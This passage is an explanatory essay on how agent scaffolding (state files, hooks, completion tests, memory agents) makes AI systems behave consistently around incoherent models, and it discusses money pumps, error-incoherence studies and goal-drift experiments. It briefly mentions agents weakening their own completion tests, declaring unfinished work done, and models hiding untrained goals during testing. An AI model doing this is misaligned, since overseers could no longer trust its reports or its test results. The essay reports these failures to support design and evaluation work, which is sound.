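# Coherence supplied by scaffolding and system design rather than by the model

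## What coherence means, and how a system can have it when its model does not

A large language model is a neural network that, by itself, only maps an input text to an output text. A product that repairs software or buys parts for a factory therefore also needs software that stores instructions, looks things up, runs commands and checks results, and often a person who approves the outcome. Engineers call the surrounding software a scaffold or harness. The system is the model, the scaffold and any human review together, as sold to a customer.

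Coherence, loosely, is how well an agent's choices and actions fit together. AI risk researchers care about it because a machine that steadily pursues the wrong goal is dangerous in a different way from one that makes random mistakes. A whole system can be more or less coherent than the model inside it.

### The agent loop

A language-model agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model then produces its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. This process, called sampling, is why the same prompt can yield different outputs. If the output is a message to the user, the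 turn ends. If it is a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the scaffold runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example in its documentation. A user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first pass, the model outputs a call to run the test suite, and the scaffold runs it and returns three failures. On the second pass, the scaffold fetches the code and the tests. On the third, the model outputs an edit and another call to run the suite, and all three tests pass. The fourth output is plain text reporting the fix, so the loop stops.

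Nothing inside the model carries over from one call to the next. An agent appears to remember its assignment because the scaffold sends the assignment again with each call. Codex, for example, resends the conversation with every request, which Bolin says keeps the requests fully stateless. A model can take in only so much text per call, so when the history grows too long, the scaffold replaces it with something shorter. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this, and advises putting lasting rules in a file that the scaffold inserts into every request.

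The scaffold also controls whether the model's outputs take effect. If a model produces an order for ten thousand valves, ordinary code determines whether the order goes out. In Anthropic's scaffold, a developer can attach a hook, which is code that can block a tool call before it runs. If the hook blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message, and its next output typically takes a different approach. Developers can also cap the number of turns and the money spent.

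### Compound AI systems

Researchers call such combinations compound AI systems, a term from a post by Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, a university laboratory. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) credits Zaharia and colleagues with defining a compound AI system as one that tackles AI tasks with several interacting components rather than a single statistical model. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, write such a system as a function f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C is the set of other components, such as search tools and memory stores, and D is the design that determines how the parts connect. They leave out work that only retrains the model.

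Two products can contain the same model and differ only in their design, D, and any difference in how consistently they behave then comes from D. Developers cannot tune D quite as they tune a neural network. Training a network relies on backpropagation, which works out how each internal number should change to reduce the error and requires every step to be differentiable. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* points out that compound systems contain parts that are not differentiable. Developers therefore use other methods, such as having a second model comment on the prompts or propose a new arrangement of the parts.

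### Preference coherence and the money pump

The oldest of the three senses of coherence, preference coherence, comes from economics and philosophy. An agent has it if its choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) breaks this into two conditions. Completeness means the agent can compare any two options (ties are allowed). Transitivity means that if it ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it ranks C at least as high as A. For a finite set of options, the two conditions hold exactly when one can give each option a number, its utility, so that the agent always favours the option with the higher number.

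Most real choices involve chance, and expected-utility theory extends the idea to them. Let an option lead to outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Its expected utility is the sum of the utilities, each weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose supplier A delivers on time with probability 0.9, and the buyer assigns utility 10 to a timely delivery and 2 to a late one. The expected utility of choosing A is 9 + 0.2 = 9.2. Supplier B is cheaper, so the buyer assigns utility 12 to a timely delivery from B and 4 to a late one, but B delivers on time with probability only 0.6. The expected utility of choosing B is therefore 7.2 + 1.6 = 8.8. An expected-utility maximizer always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, so it picks A.

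The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out a 1944 theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and also satisfy continuity and independence, then some utility function represents them as maximizing expected utility. Continuity requires that, for a best, a middle and a worst option, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, at the same odds, leaves their order unchanged. The agent need not calculate expected utilities. On one common reading, the utility function is only a convenient description of the preferences and matches no quantity inside the agent. One can therefore apply the description to a whole system without first finding a utility function in its model.

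Suppose a purchasing agent prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utilities fit these preferences, because they would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). Suppose also that the agent has a contract with A and would pay a fee of 10 to switch to a supplier it prefers, and that a broker knows all this.

| Step | Swap accepted | Contract held | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | A | 0 |
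| 1 | A for C | C | 10 |
| 2 | C for B | B | 20 |
| 3 | B for A | A | 30 |

The agent likes every swap, but it ends with the contract it started with and is 30 poorer, and the broker can then repeat the cycle. A series of trades that leaves an agent with a sure loss, even though the agent accepts each one, is called a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of a professor who cycles through three job contracts in the same order, paying a dean 20 dollars for each swap and losing 60 dollars in total.

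In this form, the pump works only on an agent that considers each offer in isolation. If the purchasing agent knows all three offers in advance, it can reason backwards. If it held B at the last step, it would pay to return to A, so accepting B at the second step would leave it with A and two more fees paid. It prefers C to A, so it refuses the second swap and keeps C, having paid 10 only once.

Gustafsson grants that foresight blocks the standard money pump, but offers a version that it does not block. In the purchasing agent's case, the broker first offers to let the agent keep A for good if it pays 10. If the agent declines, the broker will offer a free swap to B, and if it declines again, a free swap to C. The agent foresees that it would accept the last offer, because it prefers C to A. It would therefore accept the second offer, because it prefers B to C. It prefers keeping A to ending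 up with B, even at a cost of 10, so it pays at once, although it could have kept A for free by declining all three offers.

Gustafsson objects to the cycle in the preferences, since each single choice is sensible given that cycle. People disagree about whether we can use such arguments to predict the behavior of capable AI systems.

### Goal consistency

The second sense is goal consistency, which a system has if its actions keep serving the same goal throughout a long task. The agent loop makes this harder because the model receives the goal only as text in the prompt.

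Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, think that agents built on language models will struggle to stay coherent. The model keeps no state between calls, its outputs are sampled at random, and small changes of wording can alter them a great deal. A memory store adds text to the prompt but doesn't change the model, so the next output may still contradict that text. On their account, scaffolding can reduce these faults but cannot remove them, at least without giving up the breadth that makes the models useful.

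This argument is based on how the models work and doesn't include a count of how often agents lose their goals. Perrier and Bennett concede that the extent of the problem is largely an empirical question. Much depends on what happens after a bad output. If the scaffold catches it before it has any effect, the system remains consistent even though the model was not.

### Error-incoherence

The third sense is statistical, and comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They put the same question to one fixed model many times, usually at least 30, and split its error in two:

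error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, with both summed over a set of questions. It runs from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes have no common direction.

Imagine three models that estimate a delivery time whose true value is 20 days, scored by squared error. The first answers 26 on every run. Its error is 36, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second answers 17 on half its runs and 23 on the rest. Its average is right, its variance is 9, and its error-incoherence is 1. The third alternates between 21 and 27, which gives a squared bias of 16, a variance of 9 and an error-incoherence of 9/25, or 0.36. The second model is the most accurate and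 also the most incoherent, so error-incoherence means little unless the total error is reported with it. Computing it also requires a correct answer, because bias is measured relative to one. For open-ended safety questions, where no single answer is right, Hägele and colleagues report only how widely the answers vary.

### Having one without the others

People use "coherent" for all of these, and the meanings are easy to confuse. A model that compares the three suppliers 30 times and returns the same cycle on every run has no variance. If the correct order is A, B, C, it gets the same one of the three pairs wrong every time. Its error-incoherence is therefore 0, but the broker can still take 30 from it on every round because its preferences form a cycle.

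Or suppose that the model always ranks supplier A above B and B above C, and the task is to have 500 valves delivered by 1 November. Halfway through, the scaffold shortens the history and removes the deadline. The system still ranks the suppliers the same way, but it has lost the goal, so it orders from A for delivery in January.

The most important case is a coherent system built on an incoherent model. Suppose the same task, with a budget of 40,000, goes to a model that has the supplier cycle and makes a random slip in one of every five draft orders, on average. The scaffold keeps the goal in a file and inserts it into every call. It checks each draft against the required quantity, date and price, and returns any that fail for another try. It also blocks the cancellation of signed contracts. If the slips are independent and the check catches all of them, the chance that three drafts in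 a row fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three suppliers can meet the terms, the valves will very probably arrive on time and within budget. The broker earns nothing because each of his swaps requires a cancellation.

That system has goal consistency, although its model has neither of the other two kinds of coherence. The scaffold kept the cycle from doing harm on this task but did not remove it. The cycle will reappear if the system is offered different pairs of suppliers on separate new orders.

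None of this makes a system safe. If the manager had written the wrong goal into the file, the same checks would have kept the system working toward it just as reliably. Hägele and colleagues link failures dominated by bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and liken those dominated by variance to industrial accidents. A scaffold that removes only the variance does not reduce the failures that come from bias.

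### Where the parts of an agent sit

Ask where the goal of the valve-buying system is, and the answer is a text file. That sounds odd only because the usual example of an agent is a person, in whom everything comes in one body. An agent needs four things:

- goals, meaning what it acts to achieve;
- planning capacity, the ability to turn a goal and a description of the situation into an action that serves the goal;
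- situational awareness, or knowledge of the facts that bear on the goal;
- implementation capacity, the means to act.

A system's goal, situational awareness, planning and implementation capacity can come from separate sources. A driver using a navigation app chooses the destination and drives, while the app plans the route and reports traffic jams. In a purchasing system, a manager writes the goal, the stock database and suppliers' price lists provide situational awareness, the model plans, and an ordering interface with authority to pay provides implementation capacity. The scaffold carries information between them. If the developer replaces the model with a newer one, the goal does not change.

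The separation may be less complete than the diagram shows. A planning component can have its own bias, as a human adviser can, and nobody has established whether developers can build a strong general-purpose planner that has no goals of its own. If they can't, the goal in the file is only one of the goals that affect what the system does.

### The thesis

Buyers choose whole products. They care whether the valves arrive, and have little reason to ask whether the model inside would prefer supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A. The thesis to test is that developers can therefore meet the demand for consistent behaviour by engineering it around a model that stays inconsistent. The premise about markets could be true while the claim about engineering is false. Buyers might want consistent products, but developers might find that the model's inconsistency still affects the product's behaviour despite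 every layer they add.

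## Measuring how incoherent the model is on its own

A developer who claims that a scaffold made a product consistent has to know how inconsistent the model was without it. To measure that baseline, the tester runs the same task many times, presents the same choice in different orders and wordings, and gives the model a long task with pressures that conflict with its goal. The tester uses the same model version and settings as the product, switches off voting, retries and checks, and keeps every raw output, because averages hide how much the outputs vary.

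### Repeated runs

1. Collect tasks that a program can score, some easy and some hard. For the valve buyer, these might be 100 past orders with a known right quantity.
2. Run each task at least 30 times, starting from an empty conversation each time. If customers will phrase their requests in different ways, vary the phrasing too.
3. Work out the squared bias and the variance for each task, and calculate error-incoherence from their totals.
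4. Report the total error next to this ratio, then repeat the calculation separately for short runs and long ones.

Suppose the right answer is 0, and two models give four answers each.

| Outputs | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0, 4, 0, 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

Subtracting 2 from every answer eliminates the first model's error but only halves the second model's. If a scaffold instead retries until a check recognizes a right answer, the second model succeeds after a retry or two, but the first never does because all its answers are wrong. The ratio therefore helps a developer decide which kind of scaffold is worth building.

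### The Hot Mess experiments

Hägele and colleagues ran this kind of test on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). All are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They date from the summer of 2025 or earlier, so the exact levels of incoherence may not hold for current models.

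The tasks came from two multiple-choice exams (GPQA for science and MMLU for general knowledge), a questionnaire on safety topics such as being disconnected, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults to repair. On the exams, each model saw every question three times with each of 10 sets of sample questions, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as random sampling. The frontier models also gave a probability for each option, so their answers could show uncertainty. For the software tasks, the researchers recorded which unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) passed on each of 30 runs.

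The researchers first sorted the questions by how much reasoning the models wrote. Error-incoherence rose with length across all the models and tasks. Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so they also split runs of the same question at the median length and compared the two groups. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent. They found the same result on the software tasks when they measured length by the number of actions.

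By contrast, giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced error-incoherence. A developer can therefore allow more reasoning and still treat an unusually long run as a warning sign.

The results on model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy MMLU questions became less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Gemma3 models behaved similarly, but Llama3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions. Accuracy improved with size throughout. Where incoherence rose, it was because bias fell faster than variance.

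To isolate this effect, the researchers trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, but again bias shrank faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues read this as a sign that models learn the right target sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily.

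The idea goes back to a survey that one of them, Sohl-Dickstein, published in 2023. Four people listed 60 AI models, living things, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence. Within each category, the entities that one group judged smarter were judged less coherent by the other. Eleven people's opinions are weak evidence, and the coherence question combined several things, including how well one fixed utility function explained an entity's behavior and how far the entity undermined itself. A large company with many goals might score badly on the first even if it pursued each goal competently.

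### Which of these findings survive criticism

The ratio does not measure whether an agent works against itself, which is what people usually mean by incoherence. For example, a good poker player bluffs at random, and a test that marked only one move as correct would count the bluffing as variance.

Suppose a unit test passes on a share p of the runs. Then the squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the total error is 1 − p. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so for a single test it equals the pass rate, p. A model that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9 and one that passes 10% of the time scores 0.1, so the better model gets the higher incoherence score. For a whole set of tests, the ratio also depends on how the failures are spread, but comparisons between strong and weak models remain hard to interpret.

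This does not explain the result on length, because the long and short runs had similar scores. That result has a different weakness, which is that some questions may have only one wrong answer that is tempting after brief reasoning, but several that are tempting after long reasoning. Suppose a question has four options and B is correct. In 15 short runs, the model answers B nine times and C six times. In 15 long runs, it answers B nine times, and A, C and D twice each. Accuracy is 60% in both groups, but under the Brier score, one of the error measures that Hägele and colleagues used, error-incoherence is 0.60 for the short runs and 0.73 for the long ones. The difference could therefore come from how the questions are built, even if the model has no tendency to lose track of its reasoning in longer runs.

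Longer reasoning is still correlated with more incoherence, so even without knowing the cause, a developer can expect long runs to be harder to repeat. Whether longer reasoning makes a model incoherent is still an open question. The evidence on scale supports only the modest claim that making a model larger does not reliably make its errors more systematic. In their blog post on the work, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the result on long tasks their most robust.

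They also suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. But a model that hid such a goal during testing would give ordinary answers with scattered mistakes, just as a harmless model would. We can learn very little about that case from exams and small synthetic networks.

### Reordered and reworded choices

A model can give the same answer every time it is asked a question and still have preferences that form a cycle, so the second test measures its choices between options. The tester presents every pair of options several times in both orders and counts how many sets of three form a cycle. The tester needs to check the results for each order separately before combining them, because a model that always picks the first option shown will choose each option in a pair half the time overall and appear indifferent.

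Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this method to 23 models and 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. They usually asked each question ten times, and pooled the answers from both orders. They then treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². On this account, the chance that a model picks x over y is

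P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard normal distribution. If x has mean 1, y has mean 0 and both have variance 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. The better one set of means and variances predicts all the choices, the more coherent the preferences are.

The fit improved as models grew, and in the largest ones, preferences among three randomly drawn outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. When the researchers asked open questions instead, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in models as they scale.

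Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, put that conclusion to a harder test. They took 100 of the outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared each version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A set of seven passes only if the model's rate of choosing the option never falls as the option improves. For the valve buyer, the seven versions could be one supplier with seven different delivery times. A model that picks this supplier over a rival when delivery takes 20 days should pick it at least as often when delivery takes 15.

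On average, 59.5% of the sequences passed. The table gives the percentage for the six models the researchers tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |

Reasoning helped five of the six models. Size did not help consistently, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, but they did not carry that ordering over to other comparisons.

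The test is strict, though, because a single small drop fails a whole six-step sequence. If each step had an independent 8% chance of going wrong, only about 61% of sequences would pass, which is close to the average in the study. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that ignores the improvements altogether produces a flat line, which passes. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but this may partly reflect a lack of sensitivity. Its curves were notably flat, and with reasoning on, its choices followed the quality of the option in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest figure in the study.

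The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Most randomly drawn outcomes are far apart, so a model rarely ranks them inconsistently. The seven versions differ by small steps, and a model's ranking becomes inconsistent when the differences are small, as they mostly are for a purchasing agent.

Wording matters in a similar way. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into other languages, changed the punctuation and labels, and swapped in close paraphrases. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated. But the correlation over a long list can stay high even when preferences between closely ranked items reverse, and these changes barely altered the questions' meaning. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) covers a wider range of wording, with 50 prompts that ask models to choose between items such as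 numbers, names and cities. It tests whether chance could explain the differences between prompts, and concludes that the choice of prompt switches particular preferences on or off. *Style over Story* (2025) cites earlier work in which small changes of phrasing or order altered models' answers, and shuffles its 200 options between runs for that reason. A tester should also shuffle the options between runs, and should use the wording that the product will use.

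Even a stable preference ranking may not predict what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models a reward for better work, using outcomes that ranked high in the models' own choices. They concluded that coherent choices in preference tests are no evidence that the preferences motivate the model or affect its behavior elsewhere.

### Holding a goal under pressure

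For the third test, the tester writes a goal into the standing instructions and runs a long task twice, once without interruption and once with messages that argue for a different goal but don't order the agent to adopt it. The valve buyer might have to minimize cost while colleagues keep writing to praise a faster, more expensive supplier. Actions are better evidence than statements here, so the tester measures how much the agent spends with each supplier.

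Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built such a test around a simulated investment fund. The agent had to maximize profit or minimize carbon emissions, while emails and news stories pushed it toward the other goal. Their drift score is the share of the budget the agent put into stocks that fit its assigned goal in the run without this pressure, minus the share in the run with it. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the drift is 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each run.

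When the instructions only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Adding a few sentences saying that this was the agent's only goal, and that it should ignore the other, reduced drift significantly in every case. Drift scores therefore depend on the instructions as well as the model. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra scaffolding, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

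Newer models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models run the fund for 30 steps with strong instructions, and only GPT-4o-mini drifted appreciably. They then had other models take over a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and run the fund for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal, and in a longer version, where the goal changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 did. The others usually put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. A product that starts a job on a cheap model and passes it to a better one creates the same situation.

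An agent's own history can have this effect too. The researchers ran agents for 15 steps with the profit goal, then changed the goal in the instructions to emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. With reasoning on, Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. So a developer who edits the goal file halfway through a task cannot assume the agent will follow the new text.

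A quick check of obedience can't replace these measurements. Menon and colleagues gave models one goal in the standing instructions and a contradictory one in the user's message. Qwen3-235B was among the best at following the standing instructions, yet it drifted in several of the longer tests. The effect of an inherited transcript also differed between the fund and a simulated emergency room, so a good result on one task does not carry over to another.

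Small samples also limit these measurements. Menon and colleagues ran each fund experiment 10 times. If none of a test's 10 runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. No test of this kind isolates the model completely, because a long task needs at least a loop, some tools and a record of what has happened. The fairest baseline is the simplest loop that can finish the job, run on the same tasks the full scaffold will face.

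## Keeping the goal, the plan and the task state outside the model

In the drift tests, the goal stayed in the agents' instructions throughout, and some agents still abandoned it. On long jobs, the goal can also disappear when the scaffold shortens the history. Developers deal with both problems by keeping a task state, a written record of the goal, the plan, the finished steps and the open ones. The scaffold stores this record in files or a database, and each call to the model starts from it and whatever remains of the conversation.

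Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) review this practice and several related ones in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, using an idea from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. A shopping list replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easier one of recognizing it on paper, without improving the shopper's memory. Zhou and colleagues argue that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability came from changes like this around an unchanged model. Their claim is an interpretation of the literature, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the benefit.

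The idea became popular in spring 2023 with AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two open-source programs that ran a model in a loop over a goal and a to-do list. Research systems from the same year focused on memory. Reflexion kept written lessons from earlier attempts, and MemGPT moved text between the prompt and external storage, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk.

### The procedure

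Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) reports that Opus 4.5, running in a loop over many sessions, could not build a good web application from a request as short as "build a clone of claude.ai". Often the agent tried to build everything at once, ran out of context partway through a feature, and left the next session to guess what the half-written code was for. Later in a project, a new session would see that some features worked and declare the whole job done. To fix this, Anthropic's engineers gave the first session its own prompt, which asks the model to write files that every later session reads.

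In general form, the procedure has six steps:

1. Write the goal, the constraints and a completion test to a file before any work starts. The agent must be able to run the test, so that it can't stop at something that merely looks finished.
2. Break the work into items, each with a status. For the chat site, Anthropic's first session wrote more than 200 features, each marked as failing until a check passed. With such a list, a later session cannot mistake some progress for completion. Working on one item at a time also prevents half-built features from piling up.
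3. Put the goal, the constraints and the open items into the prompt at every call. They then survive when the scaffold trims the history.
4. Log each attempt and its result, including failures, so that the agent doesn't repeat a fix that has already failed.
5. When the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) is nearly full, summarize the history or start a new session from the files. Otherwise the session ends at an arbitrary point.
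6. After any stop, resume from a checkpoint, meaning a saved version of the work that passed its tests. This keeps the agent from building on broken code.

A short record is useful even when the full history would fit in the context window, because models recall a given item less accurately as the prompt grows. Anthropic calls this effect context rot. According to Agentic AI's *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a Claude agent playing Pokémon kept precise tallies over thousands of game steps by writing notes outside its context.

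The fifth step can use either compaction or a context reset. In compaction, the same session continues from a summarized history. In a context reset, a fresh session starts with only a handoff file. A reset needs a more complete handoff file, because the next session loses anything the file leaves out. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work too early as its context filled, and that compaction did not fix this, so the scaffold had to use resets. The problem largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, and the developer dropped the resets.

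The follow-up also changed how the system defined "done". Before each stage of work, the coding agent proposed what it would build and how to test it, and a second agent reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. One stage had 27 criteria for completion. After Opus 4.6 came out, the developer removed the stages but kept the planning step, because without it the model built a smaller product. A builder should therefore retest each part of the procedure when the model changes, by removing one part at a time.

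Anthropic's evidence is an engineer's account with few measurements. In its most detailed comparison, a single agent built a game maker whose characters didn't respond to the controls, while the full scaffold built one that the developer could play. The scaffold cost more than 20 times as much. It also included the second agent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the files.

### A coding task through an interruption

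Suppose the company that runs the valve-buying system wants its ordering software to warn the buyer about late deliveries. In its first session, a coding agent writes the state file and finishes the first item. In the second, the agent logs that it is about to add a column to the orders table, and the scaffold runs the command. The server loses power before the result reaches the log.

| Entry in the state file | After the power failure | After the next session |
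|---|---|---|
| Goal | Email the buyer once about each order that will be late | Same |
| Constraint | Do not change the payments table | Same |
| Completion test | All tests pass, and a trial late order produces exactly one email | Same |
| 1. Save the supplier's promised date | Verified | Verified |
| 2. Add a "warning sent" column | In progress | Verified |
| 3. Check open orders nightly and send emails | Not started | Not started |
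| 4. Show warnings on the order page | Not started | Not started |
| Checkpoint | Code after item 1 | Code after item 2 |
| Last log entry | About to add the column | Column already existed, so not added again. Test passes. Next: item 3 |

The agent starts the third session with no memory of the second. WalkingLabs' *Coding Agent Startup Flow*, a page from an online course, gives a routine for starting a session. The agent confirms it is in the right folder, reads the progress file and the feature list, looks at recent saved versions, and runs the setup script and a basic test. It repairs anything broken before it picks one unfinished item. In this case, the agent reads that item 2 is in progress, inspects the database and finds that the column is already there. It runs the item's test, marks the item as verified and saves a checkpoint.

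Without the file, the agent would have had to infer the plan from the code, and it might have mistaken the first item for the whole feature. If it had read the file but not checked the database, it would have run the command again. Adding a column twice only causes an error, but if the interrupted step had been an order for 500 valves, repeating it would have brought the total to 1,000. For such steps, the scaffold should write a unique order number to the file before sending the order, so that the supplier's system can reject a duplicate.

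### Who writes what, and in which format

Free text can hold reasons and doubts, but ordinary code can't easily check it. If the file follows a fixed schema, with set fields and a few allowed statuses for each item, the scaffold can count the open items and keep the agent from finishing while any remain. According to a write-up of a 2026 talk at the AI Engineer Europe conference, Anthropic's team kept its feature list in JSON, a structured format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it. The progress log was a plain text file. That division makes sense for most projects, since the log mainly has to be understandable to the next session.

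The agent should not be able to change the goal or the completion test on its own, because weakening a test is often easier than passing it. JR Academy, a training company, recommends a feature list that the agent cannot alter. But with a locked list, the agent can't make corrections when it discovers that the goal is impossible or the test is wrong. The scaffold can provide a separate field where the agent proposes changes and a person accepts or rejects them.

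When the person changes the goal, editing the file may not be enough, because the agent's history can lead it to keep pursuing the old one, as in the investment-fund tests. Resetting the context at that point removes the old conversation, but the agent still holds the stocks it has already bought.

The plan needs looser rules, since the agent learns as it works. Anthropic's developer told the planning agent to specify what the product should do and leave most technical details open, because a wrong detail in the plan would spread to everything built on it.

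### When a stored fact should reach the model

A stored fact has no effect until it enters a prompt, and the model may ignore it even then. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "behavioral state decay" for cases where information stops shaping the next action when it should, although it may still be in the context. In one of the paper's airline tasks, a customer claimed Gold status, but the records showed an ordinary membership. The agent paid compensation based on the claim, but did not when it was reminded to rely on verified records.

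A builder can load a fact into every session, fetch it when needed, or keep it out of the prompt and let code enforce it. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, text that always loads uses tokens in every session, text fetched on demand uses them only when the agent fetches it, and a rule enforced by a test uses none. For the late-delivery feature, a test that fails if the payments table changes protects the table whether or not the constraint is in the model's context. Many facts can't be enforced by a test, however, and for those it matters when the model receives them.

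Wu and colleagues at Meta used a second model, the memory agent, to time reminders to the working agent. The memory agent runs at every step and sees the task, the last eight messages and a memory bank. The bank has a private note on progress, a list of stable facts, and a list of what the working agent tried and how it turned out. The memory agent first adds or deletes entries in the bank, then either writes a short reminder for the working agent's next call or sends nothing.

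The tests used 85 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 278 simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the work, the number of command-line tasks completed rose from 32 (37.6%) to 39 (45.9%). When Opus 4.6 did the work, it rose by only two. On the conversations, Sonnet improved from 55.0% to 61.8% and Opus from 66.2% to 68.7%.

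A second experiment on the conversations, again with Sonnet, removed parts of the design. In this experiment, the full memory agent scored 61.2%, slightly lower than in the main results.

| Setup | Conversations passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 alone | 55.0 |
| Whole memory bank shown at every step | 58.6 |
| Reminders, but no memory bank | 60.8 |
| Mem0, a general memory-retrieval system | 60.8 |
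| Full memory agent | 61.2 |
| Memory bank, with a reminder at every step | 61.5 |

Each task ran once per setup, and one conversation changes a score by about 0.4 percentage points, so the bottom four rows are practically tied. Wu and colleagues prefer an average that weights the airline, retail and telecom tasks equally. On that measure, the full agent still leads the version that always sends a reminder only narrowly, by 64.3% to 63.5%. The experiment supports sending the model a few selected reminders, but it gives little reason to prefer one selection method over another.

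It also gives only weak support for the memory bank, because reminders without one produced most of the gain. Some of the improvement may come simply from having Opus, a stronger model than Sonnet, review each step. On the airline tasks, though, reminders without a bank reduced the score from 68% to 62%, while the full agent raised it to 78%. A weak memory agent can also lower scores. When Wu and colleagues used an untrained 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as the memory agent on another set of tasks, the average score fell from 0.709 to 0.693. Training the model raised the score to 0.734.

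### Storing beliefs as well as facts

It is a fact that a supplier promised to deliver the valves on 28 October, but only a belief that they will arrive that day. If the file holds only facts, the model must redo its reasoning at every call and may reach different conclusions. If the file holds beliefs in the same form as facts, an early guess can influence the rest of the job. The alternative is to store each belief with its source and a level of confidence.

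Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, built a scaffold around such a record. The record contains the goal, a description of the relevant part of the world, and separate lists of what the agent still has to find out and what it still has to achieve. Every description of an object or relation includes its source and a confidence level. At each step, the agent picks one item from the lists, acts, and drafts an update to the record. A checker looks for contradictions within the draft, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for conflicts with what the agent observed. The agent revises the draft before the scaffold saves it.

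A consistent record doesn't guarantee progress, so the scaffold also calculates a health score over the last few steps:

H = 1 − P × max(S, R)

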